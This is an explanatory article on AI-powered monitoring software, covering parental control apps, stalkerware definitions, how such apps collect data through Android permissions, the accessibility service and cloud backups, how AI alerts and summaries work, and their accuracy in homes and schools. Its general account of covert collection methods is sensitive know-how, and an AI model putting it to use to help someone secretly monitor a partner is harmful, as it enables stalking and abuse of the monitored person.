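# AI-Powered Monitoring Software: Child Safety, Covert Surveillance and Partner Abuse

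## What is monitoring software, and when is it called stalkerware?

Monitoring software collects data from one person's phone, tablet or computer and sends it to someone else. The data usually includes the phone's location, text messages and call records, and often chats, photos and browsing history. Many current products also use AI to scan the data and flag whatever looks dangerous. The monitoring party is whoever receives the data, and the monitored person is whoever's device or account it comes from.

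A mother can use monitoring software to follow her 12-year-old son's messages and whereabouts, and a husband can use the same product, with the same functions and web page, to follow his wife's. mSpy has had both kinds of customer. heise online's *mSpy*, a German news report on a data leak at the company, describes advertising for "the best cell phone tracking app for parental control" and adds that jealous partners in particular use such apps without the other person's consent. *Mobile Spy Software Maker mSpy Hacked, Customer Data Leaked* (Dissent, 2015) quotes the journalist Brian Krebs, who wrote that mSpy claimed to help more than two million people spy on the devices of "their kids and partners".

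A dual-use app has a legitimate purpose but can also be used to monitor someone without their consent. Stalkerware is a harsher term for software that lets someone secretly monitor another person's device without that person's consent. Researchers disagree about which software counts as stalkerware, partly because the products on sale vary.

### The main kinds of product

Phone makers and online services supply some monitoring tools themselves. Apple's Screen Time and Google's Family Link let parents limit a child's time on the phone and block apps, and both companies offer location sharing. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organization, argues that these built-in options leave no justification for separate apps with surveillance functions. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) cites a survey in which about 80% of British parents used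 at least one parental control, most often a home broadband filter or a phone app.

Parental control apps are sold for supervising children. Those in the official stores typically combine time limits and content filters with location tracking, and some also monitor messages. Parents usually see the results in a second app or a separate parent mode. Google allows these apps if they meet certain conditions, including showing a notification that stays visible while the app runs.

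Other parental control apps come from the vendor's own website. Installing an app from outside the official store is called sideloading. Maier and colleagues searched the web using terms a parent might use and found 44 working Android products that were not in Google's store. Bark, a well-known American product, left the store after Google restricted apps that monitor children's text messages. Its maker told parents that it disagreed with the decision. Some vendors argue that children learn to remove store apps, and distributing an app outside the store also lets its maker avoid the store's commission. Two companies offer the parent's app in the store and the child's app on their own site. Sideloaded apps are not necessarily disguised, and Bark's appears on the child's phone under its own name and icon.

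Some vendors promise secrecy outright. PortSwigger, a security company with its own news service, quoted one vendor's assurance that "your spouse will never know that they are being monitored". Such vendors are selling covert mode, a setting or design that hides the software from the monitored person. The app may show no icon or notification, or it may use the name of an ordinary system component. Some products marketed to families also have covert mode. SpyX is marketed as parental control software but runs without icons or notifications, according to TechRadar's *Stalkerware data breach potentially hits over 2 million users*, published after a data leak from the company.

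### Where the data comes from

On Android, monitoring apps get most of their data through ordinary permissions. An app's developer must declare which parts of the phone the app will use, such as location, contacts or the microphone, and Android then asks the user to allow or refuse access. The weakness is that anyone holding the phone can respond, so a husband who sets up the app on his wife's phone can grant the permissions himself.

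Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Thwart Me If You Can*, examined the code of 8,421 Android samples to see what they could collect. About 91% could track location, 70% could read text messages, 54% could read the call log, 43% took periodic screenshots, and 35% could take photographs with the phone's camera. The samples came from a list of apps that security specialists had identified as stalkerware, and many were versions of the same app, so the figures don't describe the whole market for monitoring software.

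Chats inside WhatsApp or Snapchat are harder to reach, because Android keeps each app's stored data away from other apps. Many products get around this with the accessibility service, an Android function that lets tools for disabled users, such as screen readers, read the screen and act on it. A monitoring app with the same access can copy a conversation as it appears. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects a message on its way between phones, and the recipient's phone has to display the words in readable form. All 20 of the sideloaded apps that Maier and colleagues tested used the accessibility service, as did 14 of 20 apps from Google's store. Jadhav and colleagues found only 7% of their samples using it to capture screen content. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Maier's team recorded whether apps on sale in 2024 used the permission at all, while Jadhav's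 team counted an app only if its code watched the screen. Jadhav's larger collection also ended in 2022 and included many apps written for much older versions of Android.

Device administrator rights let an app lock the phone or change its password, and nobody can uninstall the app without first withdrawing them. The apps that Maier and colleagues tested used these rights mainly to hinder removal, and the rights were about as common in store apps (15 of 20) as in sideloaded ones (16 of 20). This helps a parent whose teenager keeps deleting the app, but it also makes it harder for a woman to remove her partner's software from her phone.

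Some monitoring involves no app on the phone. Phones routinely save a copy of their contents to the maker's cloud service, and a person who can sign in to the account may be able to obtain that copy from anywhere. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Spyware SpyX alleged data breach exposes nearly 2 million users*, which reproduces a TechCrunch report, describes this as the usual method for iPhones. Have I Been Pwned's *SpyX Data Breach* reports that the exposed files contained Apple account passwords in plain text, probably for monitoring people through the cloud. Certo's *Can Your iCloud Account Be Hacked in 2025?* reports that recent restrictions by Apple make it much harder for outside services to fetch a backup, though Certo is a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject. The Coalition Against Stalkerware, an alliance of security companies and victim support groups,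 also describes products that use backups saved to a computer. These suit someone who lives with the monitored person, or who still sees them regularly because they share the care of a child.

The reliance on backups comes from Apple's limits on installing software. Android users can install software from anywhere, but Apple has long restricted iPhone owners to its own store. To put a full monitoring app on an iPhone, someone generally has to break these restrictions first, which is called jailbreaking. *The State of Stalkerware in 2023*, an annual report by the antivirus company Kaspersky, gives this as the reason such apps are much rarer on iPhones. The difference is now slightly smaller in the European Union, where the Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow software from outside its store. Most research, including both technical studies above, covers only Android, which had about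 70% of the market in early 2024.

### What the word "stalkerware" covers

Vendors once openly marketed this software to suspicious spouses. Doerfler's research slides in *Mobile Spyware in Abusive Relationships* reproduce a sales page headed "Catch Cheating Spouses". After American prosecutors charged the maker of an app called StealthGenie in 2014, some sellers began marketing their software for monitoring children and employees instead. In November 2019, ten organizations, including Kaspersky, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), founded the Coalition Against Stalkerware.

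One of the Coalition Against Stalkerware's first tasks was to define stalkerware. Until then, the security industry had neither a standard definition nor shared criteria for detection, according to NNEDV's *The National Network to End Domestic Violence Joins Launch of Coalition*. One antivirus company could therefore call a product a threat while a competitor ignored it. The Coalition's *Information for tech companies* now defines stalkerware as software, available directly to individuals, that lets a remote user monitor another person's device without that person's consent and "without explicit, persistent notification", in a manner that may facilitate partner surveillance, harassment, abuse, stalking or violence. A note adds that access to the phone or knowledge of its password does not amount to consent.

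The definition deliberately leaves out how a seller describes the product. The Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Defining the Problem of Stalkerware* explains that the Coalition chose to look at technical features because most stalkerware is sold as something respectable, such as parental control or anti-theft software. The detection criteria do consider marketing, but only as evidence against a product, so an app that advertises covert spying meets them on that ground.

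*The Predator in Your Pocket*, a 2019 study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, defines stalkerware as any software used for partner violence, abuse or harassment, so even a phone's built-in friend-finding function can qualify. Google's definition resembles the Coalition's but makes exceptions for certain purposes. According to *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion*, a paper by Google staff (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024), Google accepts surveillance apps designed and marketed exclusively for parents or for managing a company's devices, provided they meet its other conditions. It doesn't accept apps for tracking a spouse, even with the spouse's consent.

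Researchers have not agreed on the key features of stalkerware either, according to Maier and colleagues, who use the word broadly. In *What is tech abuse and how can we tackle it?*, the British research group VISION finds no agreed definition of the wider field of technology-facilitated abuse and warns that this hinders attempts to measure it. The choice of definition affects what is counted. Kaspersky counts only apps that meet the Coalition's criteria, so its figures may leave out a man who follows his former wife through an ordinary family locator, though Citizen Lab would call his app stalkerware.

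### Telling protection from stalking

People deciding whether to call monitoring software stalkerware often consider five things: whether the monitored person knows, whether they consent, how old they are, what the monitoring is for, and how much data it collects. Each matters, but relying on any one alone gives the wrong answer in some ordinary cases.

A man who tells his wife that he has put an app on her phone and will notice if she removes it is plainly abusing her, even though the monitoring is not secret. Kleidermacher and colleagues, who interviewed domestic abuse support groups, report that targets often know about the software and leave it in place for fear of retaliation, and that abusers often disclose it as part of the abuse. Read literally, the Coalition's definition requires both a lack of consent and a lack of persistent notification, so an app that displays a constant notice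 would not count as stalkerware, however frightened the phone's owner was.

Consent looks like the better test, but people can be pressured into giving it. Kleidermacher and colleagues locate the critical difference in consent, or else in a law that permits the tracking. If a woman accepts location tracking because her boyfriend rages whenever she refuses, her agreement should not reassure anyone. Kaspersky commissioned a survey of 21,000 people in 21 countries in January 2024, and 10% said they had felt pressured by a partner into installing a monitoring app. A strict rule of consent would also classify every web filter for small children as stalkerware, because a six-year-old cannot weigh up what the filter records.

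The rule this suggests, that parents may monitor their children but nobody may monitor an adult, misses some cases. After a separation, a father who tracks his daughter's phone also learns where her mother now lives, and Jadhav and colleagues note that abusers sometimes give a victim's children phones with the software already installed. A relative may also have good reason to track an adult, such as a parent with dementia who gets lost on the way home.

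The purpose of monitoring software is hard to establish from outside. Sellers' statements are a poor guide because they may advertise differently out of view. Citizen Lab found text advertising spousal spying hidden in the code of mSpy's website, where search engines would pick it up but ordinary visitors would not see it. Buyers' statements are not much more reliable, since a husband may say, and even believe, that he tracks his wife's movements to keep her safe.

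The amount of data collected can also be misleading. A mother who reads all of her ten-year-old's messages, with the child's knowledge, collects far more than a man who sees only his partner's location. Yet the location may be enough to show him that his partner has gone to a shelter. About 12% of the samples that Jadhav and colleagues studied could report when a phone entered or left a chosen area, a function parents can also use to check that a child has reached school.

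An app store or virus scanner can check an app's code to see what it collects and whether it hides, but the code doesn't show the relationship between the two people or whether one of them is afraid. Whether the app counts as stalkerware can also change while the software stays the same. A couple may agree to share their locations for a holiday, then separate a year later with the sharing still on. For this reason, the Coalition's detection criteria refer to "continuous" consent, which a person can withdraw, provided they remember that the sharing exists and can safely turn it off.

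## What does AI add to monitoring software?

Older monitoring software copied a phone's messages, and the person monitoring had to read them. AI can do most of that reading. It can flag the few messages that look worrying or summarize a long conversation in a few lines, so one person can learn a lot about another in a minute.

mSpy still works largely in the old way. For All About Cookies' *mSpy Review 2026*, a consumer site's hands-on test, reviewers installed the product on their own phone. They could see all the conversations but had to do "a lot of manual monitoring" to find any problem in them.

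### How much reading AI saves

Suppose a 14-year-old girl sends and receives 300 messages a day, or 2,100 a week. *AI-Powered Insights* (Paredes, 2024) mentions a similar volume, "thousands of texts per week," when introducing the summaries in BrightCanary, a parental control app for Apple devices. If her mother takes five seconds to open and read each message, reading them all takes 25 minutes a day, or about 152 hours a year.

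Summaries cut this to about a minute, assuming each covers 100 messages and takes 20 seconds to read. Alerts can take even less time. MMGuardian, a parental control company, says on its sales page *Best App to Monitor Kids Phones* that its software had scanned 4 billion messages and sent 13.5 million alerts by the end of 2023. That is one alert for every 296 messages, so the girl's mother would receive about one a day.

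The reading speeds are assumptions. MMGuardian's figure is an average across all its customers, so one child might set off no alerts for weeks and another several in an evening. But without AI, even a mother who skims each message in two seconds needs ten minutes a day.

### From the phone to the parent's screen

Monitoring software first has to obtain the text it will analyze. Ordinary text messages are already text, but chats inside other apps may be captured as screenshots, which need text recognition before a program can search them. Photos and recordings need separate models. KidsGuard Pro advertises monitoring of WhatsApp voice messages. *How Parents Can Monitor AI Companion Apps* (Paredes, 2025) describes a BrightCanary keyboard for the child's iPhone that analyzes what the child types in every app. A keyboard alone captures only the child's half of a conversation, so it would miss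 a stranger's request for a photo and record only the reply. It can also capture text that is never sent. When the All About Cookies reviewers typed a cat's name into a message, deleted it and wrote "cat" instead, mSpy's keystroke recorder kept both versions.

Next the software joins the fragments into conversations, putting the messages in order and under the right senders' names. This step can fail too. In the same test, mSpy attributed some of the reviewers' own WhatsApp messages to the woman they were writing to. If a monitored girl's friend writes that she has taken her mother's pills and the software attributes the message to the monitored girl, no later analysis will correct the mistake.

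A classifier, a model that assigns text or images to categories such as "bullying" or "self-harm", then scores the joined text. Its developers train it on many examples that people have labeled. For each new message or stretch of conversation, it produces a score for each category, often between 0 and 1. Bark's *How does monitoring work?* lists 14 categories, including depression, weapons, phishing and predatory behavior, and adds "and more". Some makers also include categories that go well beyond danger. Qustodio's *AI-powered message alerts are here* advertises more than 20 types of "threats", including school absences and health worries.

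The software sends an alert only if a score passes a threshold. A message that scores 0.6 for self-harm triggers an alert if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8. A low threshold catches more real problems but causes more false positives, which are alerts about something harmless. The maker can set a different threshold for each category, which makes sense because missing a suicidal message does far more harm than missing a swear word. Scoring may take time. Bark says its analysis isn't instant because it covers full conversations.

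Summaries usually come from a large language model, which is trained on text and can interpret, summarize and answer questions about conversations. The app's maker sends the model the thread and written instructions. In Paredes's 2024 interview, BrightCanary's co-founder Steve Dossick lists what his company requests: a label for the thread's mood, such as Angry, Friendly or Worried; a check for nine kinds of concerning content; a short summary weighted toward recent messages; and questions to help the parent talk to the child. BrightCanary also gives the model the child's age range.

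The same kind of model can answer questions. A father could type "Is she being bullied?" and get an answer based on months of his daughter's messages without opening any of them. BrightCanary documents a more limited question feature, Ask the Canary, which offers guidance on problems such as bullying at school.

A phone can easily check messages against a list of words, but the larger models usually run on a company's servers. Bark's early system ran on processors in Amazon's cloud, according to NVIDIA's *New Service Uses Artificial Intelligence to Keep Your Kids Safe Online*. An app maker that rents a language model from another company also has to send that company the text. Dossick says BrightCanary anonymizes each thread first. Removing names helps, but a girl who mentions her school, her swimming club and her brother's operation may still be easy to identify. The app also sends her friends'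 messages, and each company that stores the messages adds another place they could leak from.

### One chat, three techniques

In an invented chat on the night before a biology test, Maya, who is 14, tells her friend Priya that she is "gonna kms" (kill myself), and Priya answers that she is "already dead lol". Priya then asks whether Maya is coming to Zoe's on Saturday, because Zoe's brother is "getting carts" (vape cartridges, which often contain cannabis). Maya replies that the others have started a new "gc" (group chat) without her and that "nobody would even notice if i wasnt there". Priya writes back "stoppp i would".

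A keyword list is the simplest way to search this chat. If the list contains "suicide", "dead", "weed" and "vape", the software flags only Priya's joke. Maya's mother could add "kms", but she would then get an alert whenever someone used it to complain about a test. A list is unlikely to include any of the words in Maya's remark about going unnoticed, because they are all ordinary.

A trained classifier can use the words around a phrase to interpret it. *An Open Letter About Why and How We Use AI at Bark* (Bason, 2021) contrasts "I hate my life because I burned my Pop-Tart" with "I hate my life because no one likes me". A keyword list treats the two alike, but a classifier trained on enough similar examples can separate them. For the same reason, the classifier would probably give Maya's test joke a low score. Whether it could interpret "carts" would depend on whether its training examples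 included the word. Maya's remark about going unnoticed is harder to classify, since she may mean the party or something much worse. A classifier that scored the sentence alone might put it near the threshold, while one that also used the news about the group chat might label it bullying.

A large language model given the whole thread has more information to use. "Kms" and "carts" probably appear many times in its training text, and it can connect the new group chat to Maya's remark a moment later. Dossick argues that older moderation tools, built for review sites such as Yelp, work poorly on children's one-word replies, abbreviations and misspellings, and that language models do better because they use context. Dossick is selling a product, but the argument fits this chat. A language model can still take the joke literally, or wrongly report that Maya plans to vape.

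The table gives the likely results for this example. They are not test results, and a particular product could do better or worse.

| Part of the chat | Keyword list | Trained classifier | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes about dying before the test | Flags "dead", and "kms" if listed | Probably no alert | Probably treated as jokes |
| Vape cartridges at the party | Missed unless "carts" is listed | Flagged if the training examples covered the slang | Probably flagged from context |
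| Maya's remark about not being noticed | Missed | Borderline, depending on the threshold | Probably linked to her exclusion |

The model's summary might read: "A friendly chat about a biology test and a party on Saturday. Maya seems upset about being left out of a group chat. There may be vaping at the party." Every sentence is accurate, but Maya's mother would not learn that it was Priya who mentioned the cartridges, that Maya never said she would go, or that Priya comforted her. She also wouldn't see what Maya wrote about going unnoticed, which she would probably want to judge for herself. If the app labels the whole thread "Friendly", she would also miss the change of mood halfway through.

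### What parental control apps offer

Pinwheel sells phones for children and gives parents an online portal containing every message. Pinwheel's *Quickly Understand Your Child's Text Conversations With Our New AI Tool* describes a button that lets parents summarize the last 20, 50 or 100 messages in a thread. The summary covers the overall tone (such as friendly, excited or upset), the main topics, and any patterns that might need attention. If a child's friends began leaving her out last week, a summary of only the last 20 messages may describe her as upset without giving the reason.

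When Bark's software detects a problem, the company sends the parent a snippet of the message and some recommended steps, but doesn't give them access to the whole phone. To illustrate its software's grasp of context, Bark uses pairs of sentences, one of which contrasts a joke that a teacher "will kill you" for being late with a child's fear that a named boy will bring a gun to school. Companies choose examples like these because the difference is clear, so they show what Bark wants the software to do but not how often it succeeds.

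The Chinese software company Wondershare says on the App Store that its FamiSafe app can "detect hidden meanings, coded language, and potential risks". Yet the same page says the app monitors calls and texts by detecting keywords and emojis, and the app's new report on social risks includes a list of frequently detected keywords. FamiSafe may well use a language model for some apps and a word list for others, but a parent who sees "AI" at the top of the page could easily assume that the more advanced method covers everything.

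A feature labelled "AI" can still rely on keyword matching. Elsa, in *Introducing AirDroid Parental Control's AI Content Detection*, explains that the feature searches a child's conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI for preset and custom keywords. The "AI" in its name partly refers to the chatbots being monitored. The product also has an AI assistant that suggests keywords when a parent enters a concern such as depression. But alerts depend on keyword matches, and AirDroid acknowledges that a troubling conversation that uses other words won't trigger one. Bason, writing for Bark, complained in 2021 that people apply the term "AI" to basic keyword matching.

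### What sellers of covert products offer

AI features are harder to find in products built for covert use. mSpy advertises keyword alerts, but these did not work when All About Cookies tested them in September 2024. The reviewers could follow the monitored phone's text messages, location and browsing history, but for Discord they saw only the names of the people they had written to. All About Cookies promotes Bark on the same page, so its ratings call for some caution, though the faults it describes are specific.

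Habas (2026), in *mSpy Review*, calls mSpy "essentially spyware" and lists call recording, live screen streaming and remote use of the camera, along with keyword alerts. These functions let the buyer collect more data but don't help interpret it. MMGuardian, a competitor, tells parents in its advertising that with mSpy they would have to read every message themselves.

eyeZy sells a feature called Magic Alerts. CiroApp, a software listing, attributes it to artificial intelligence, but Private Proxy Guide's *EyeZy Review* describes a tool that works from keywords the buyer enters. The review is at least two years old, so eyeZy may have changed the feature since then. Barchart's *Eyezy sets a new standard as the best parental control app*, a promotional article, adds that eyeZy can show parents how their children use AI and stream the child's screen live. When All About Cookies tried the product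 for its *Eyezy Review*, it found heavy surveillance but no tools for managing screen time. KidsGuard Pro advertises "advanced keyword detection" as well. Whether FlexiSPY, another covert product, uses AI to interpret messages is unclear.

Some automatic summaries need no AI. Spy Phone, a tracker for children's and employees' phones, sends a daily digest of each phone's movements, including its top speed and signs of movement after hours. A program can calculate all of this from a list of times and locations.

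Current evidence suggests that parental control apps use AI to interpret messages more than covert products do. This is limited reassurance for someone whose partner is spying on them, because anyone who has the full text of the messages can run it through a general-purpose chatbot.

### Alerts from chatbot companies

Companies that run chatbots can monitor conversations without installing anything on the phone, because the conversations take place on their servers. Since 2025, several of these companies have begun telling parents about some of what teenagers write.

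OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025 (*Introducing parental controls*). A parent and a teenager can link their accounts if both agree. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers assess possible cases of serious self-harm or disordered eating before the parent is notified. OpenAI also notifies parents if it closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence, a change that Moon reported in July 2026 (*OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). The notice briefly describes the type of concern and includes no part of the conversation. Either person can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

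Outside testers found that these notices seldom arrived. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media's research arm in October 2026, reports that testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. Alerts came only on accounts where testers had discussed sensitive topics for weeks. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the findings and defends its account-linking process.

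The Institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. That fits the pattern, but OpenAI warns that notices may take a few hours to begin after accounts are linked, which could also explain some of the missing alerts if the testers began testing right after linking them. Either way, a parent might not be alerted to a teenager's first message about suicide, since it may come from an account with no relevant history.

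One of Meta's two kinds of alert concerns searches. According to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), Instagram notifies supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly tries to search for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. These alerts became available worldwide in August 2026. In October, Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* that Meta was extending them to Facebook.

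The other concerns conversations with Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes a dedicated AI system that looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones. A person reviews every flagged chat before an alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta still alerts the parent, accepting that some alerts will be unnecessary. The service began in July 2026 in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer it globally by the end of the year.

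Parents who supervise a teenager's account can also see the general topics the teenager discusses with Meta AI. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* describes a list of up to ten topics from the past seven days, which the teenager can see as well. A question about a friend's trouble with his brothers, for instance, would appear as "Relationships". *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in October that Meta had extended this feature to its separate chatbot app. The categories are broad enough to mislead. "Health and Well-being" covers physical health as well as substance use and recovery, and Meta shows all of a topic's possible subtopics whenever one of them comes up. If a girl asked about a sprained ankle, her father could therefore see substance use listed and wonder whether she had asked about drugs.

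Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, sends parents a weekly email about a teenager's time and activity on the service, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). The email lists the characters the teenager spends most time with but leaves out the messages. ConductAtlas quotes the company's Safety Center as saying that the teenager has to start the sharing and a parent must confirm any request to stop it. The reports have mattered less since November 2025, when Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18, according to *Character.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety.

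The service itself may shut down. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) announced in October that the company had filed for bankruptcy, was looking for a buyer, and would wind the platform down if no suitable bid came. The company told users that its privacy policy still protected their information. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* raises the question of what happens to millions of private conversations when a chatbot company goes bankrupt.

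### How much the monitoring party sees

How much these systems expose depends heavily on what the person monitoring can open after receiving an alert or summary. If Maya's mother received a notice like OpenAI's about Maya's chat, she would learn only that there was a possible self-harm concern. A Bark alert might show her the remark about going unnoticed and little else. An AirDroid alert can include a screenshot, so if the same remark had triggered one, she could also have read about Zoe's brother and his cartridges. Pinwheel and BrightCanary would give her a summary and let her read the entire thread.

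Alerts without full transcripts keep most of a child's conversations private from the parent, but not from the company, whose software still has to scan them. Bark, for example, tells parents in its App Store listing that they won't have full access to everything on the phone. Even a short extract can reveal a great deal. Bason gives the example of a child whose classmates bully him over his sexuality, where a correct alert about the bullying could also disclose his sexuality to parents who didn't know. False positives expose private remarks without any benefit.

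Bason says in defense that parents could find the same information by looking through their child's phone, and that parents who use Bark typically stop doing so. If that is true, Bark may reduce the number of private messages parents read. But Bason offers no figures, and the argument doesn't apply to parents who never checked the phone.

Dossick similarly argues that BrightCanary's summaries preserve some privacy because parents needn't read every message. This is true for a mother who used to read everything and now reads only the summaries. But a mother who used to glance at a few messages now and then will learn far more. She gets an outline of every conversation, including the crushes, quarrels and complaints about parents that an alert system is supposed to ignore, and she can read the full thread when something catches her eye. Reading Maya's messages would have taken 25 minutes a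 day, which gave Maya some privacy. A summary removes that protection while leaving the full transcript available, and it saves the same amount of time for a husband who monitors his wife.

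## Are the alerts accurate, and do they make children safer?

Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 messages on children's phones signal real danger, such as a suicide plan or an adult arranging to meet a child alone, and that a monitoring system catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would send 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that concern real danger, would be below 1%.

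Most of the alerts are false because dangerous messages are rare. The system wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages, but 99,990 of the 100,000 messages are harmless, so it produces about 1,000 false alerts. A girl who sends and receives 300 messages a day would take about eleven months to reach 100,000. Her mother would get about three alerts a day, and only nine over the eleven months would be real.

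The maker can cut false alerts by raising the threshold or by adding a second check that uses the whole thread. The error rates in this table are invented to show the effect.

| Setting | Real dangers caught, out of 10 | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold: catches all, wrongly flags 5% | 10 | About 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Original threshold: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
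| High threshold: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 6 | About 100 | 6% |
| Original threshold, then a check of the whole thread | 8 | About 50 | 14% |

Raising the threshold from the original to the high one removes nine-tenths of the false alerts but misses three more real dangers. In this example, checking the thread works better because context shows that remarks like Maya's before the biology test are jokes. This second check also dismisses one real danger.

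Measuring accuracy by single messages can somewhat understate how well the software detects danger. An adult who is grooming a child (building trust in order to abuse the child sexually) may send hundreds of messages, and a parent needs an alert about only one of them. A system that misses 40% of dangerous messages could still catch nearly every dangerous conversation, unless it misses all the messages in a conversation for the same reason, such as unfamiliar slang.

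### Tests on young people's conversations

In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) ran a test that closely resembles this calculation. Twenty-six adolescents aged 12 to 18, some of them at risk of suicide, donated their Instagram messages. People labeled a sample by hand, and the researchers then tested a large language model on 7,525 messages the adolescents had received, 40 of which were harassing. They also gave the model the 50 messages that came before each one. After a second pass by the model cut false alarms from 156 to 109, it caught 60% of the harassing messages, and about 18% of the messages it flagged were harassing.

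Harassment was about 50 times as common in this sample as danger is in the worked example. With the same error rates and only 10 dangerous messages in 100,000, about 0.4% of alerts would be correct. The researchers used Llama 4 Scout, a model from 2025, and newer models may well do better. But a system that caught nine of the ten dangerous messages could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 11,000 if half its alerts were to be correct.

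People found the task hard too. The first two labelers agreed on 97% of messages, but mainly because nearly all the messages were harmless. Their agreement scored only 0.11 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. A third person settled the disagreements, so some of the model's "errors" may be cases where reasonable adults would disagree.

Developers often report accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, but this figure can hide these problems. In the worked example, a program that never sent an alert would be 99.99% accurate. *From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"* (Ma, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of 82% for a classifier that looks for bullying in single messages and 68% for one that examines whole conversations, so more context doesn't guarantee a better result.

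Grooming is harder to detect than insults because much of it is friendly. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) found that models trained for the task missed cases where the adult used indirect or coded language. The training material is part of the problem. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) explains that recent work on prevention has relied mainly on chats from internet stings, in which adults pose as children. A real 13-year-old may answer differently from a police officer who wants the suspect to keep talking. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of grooming research, lists biased data and limits of language and culture among the field's common weaknesses.

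*Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) tested whether models could recognize language that young people themselves find hurtful. The language models GPT-4o and GLM-4 showed promise, especially when they were given details such as the young person's age and gender and who made the remark. For example, "You're so annoying" may be affectionate when a girl hears it from her best friend but cruel from a classmate who has been posting about her all week.

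Errors in summaries are harder to notice than false alerts. A parent who gets an alert usually looks at the message, but a parent who reads "a friendly chat about homework" has no reason to check. At one summary per 100 messages, the software would produce about 1,100 summaries a year for the girl with 300 messages a day. If 1% were seriously wrong, her mother would read about 11 of those a year and probably believe most of them.

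Parents can't learn much about these error rates from the products. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) states that nobody has independently validated MMGuardian's suicide alerts, because the company keeps its algorithm secret, and that secrecy often hinders such testing of parental monitoring apps. A hands-on review can reveal that alerts don't arrive, as All About Cookies found with mSpy, but measuring precision takes thousands of human-labeled messages.

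### What schools have found

Schools are the best-documented users of these alerts, partly because journalists can request public districts' records. Almost half of American schoolchildren have their school devices monitored for signs of self-harm or suicide, according to a New York Times investigation described in Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024). Early systems searched for keywords. Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018) reported that GoGuardian, one of the main suppliers, added AI after its keyword system produced thousands of unnecessary alerts.

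Gaggle, a competitor, covers about 6 million students. Its software scans what they write on school accounts and devices and sends suspicious material to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think it may be serious. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also deleted pictures from a photography class as suspected nudity, and the students had to use their own copies to show the mistake.

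A precision of just over a third is far better than the 1% in the worked example. Gaggle's reviewers remove some false alarms before the school receives them, and a case can count as a real issue without involving immediate danger. When an app sends alerts straight to parents, nobody reviews them first. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) found that only 6 of 14 school monitoring companies advertised human review. It put Gaggle among those without it, but it relied on company websites, and the Associated Press describes the work of Gaggle's reviewers in some detail.

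Even with that filter, the new system produced so many alerts in Lawrence that the superintendent apologized to overwhelmed staff in December 2023, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district*. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Its officials say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

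In Vancouver, Washington, monitoring software flagged nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrollment, in a single year. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four, Bryan and Lurye (2025) report in *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'*. One of those students had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. But many alerts were serious, and a counselor told the reporters that families often hadn't known about their child's distress. Another counselor welcomed even the false alarms as a chance to meet students.

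Alerts have had serious consequences for other students. In Tennessee in 2023, friends teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied in a school chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Police arrested her the same morning. According to her family, officers strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves little time to read the rest of the chat.

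The same article reports that in Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations for mental health assessment. Some of those children may be alive as a result, and others may have learned never to write down how they feel, but the county's figures can't show how many there are of each.

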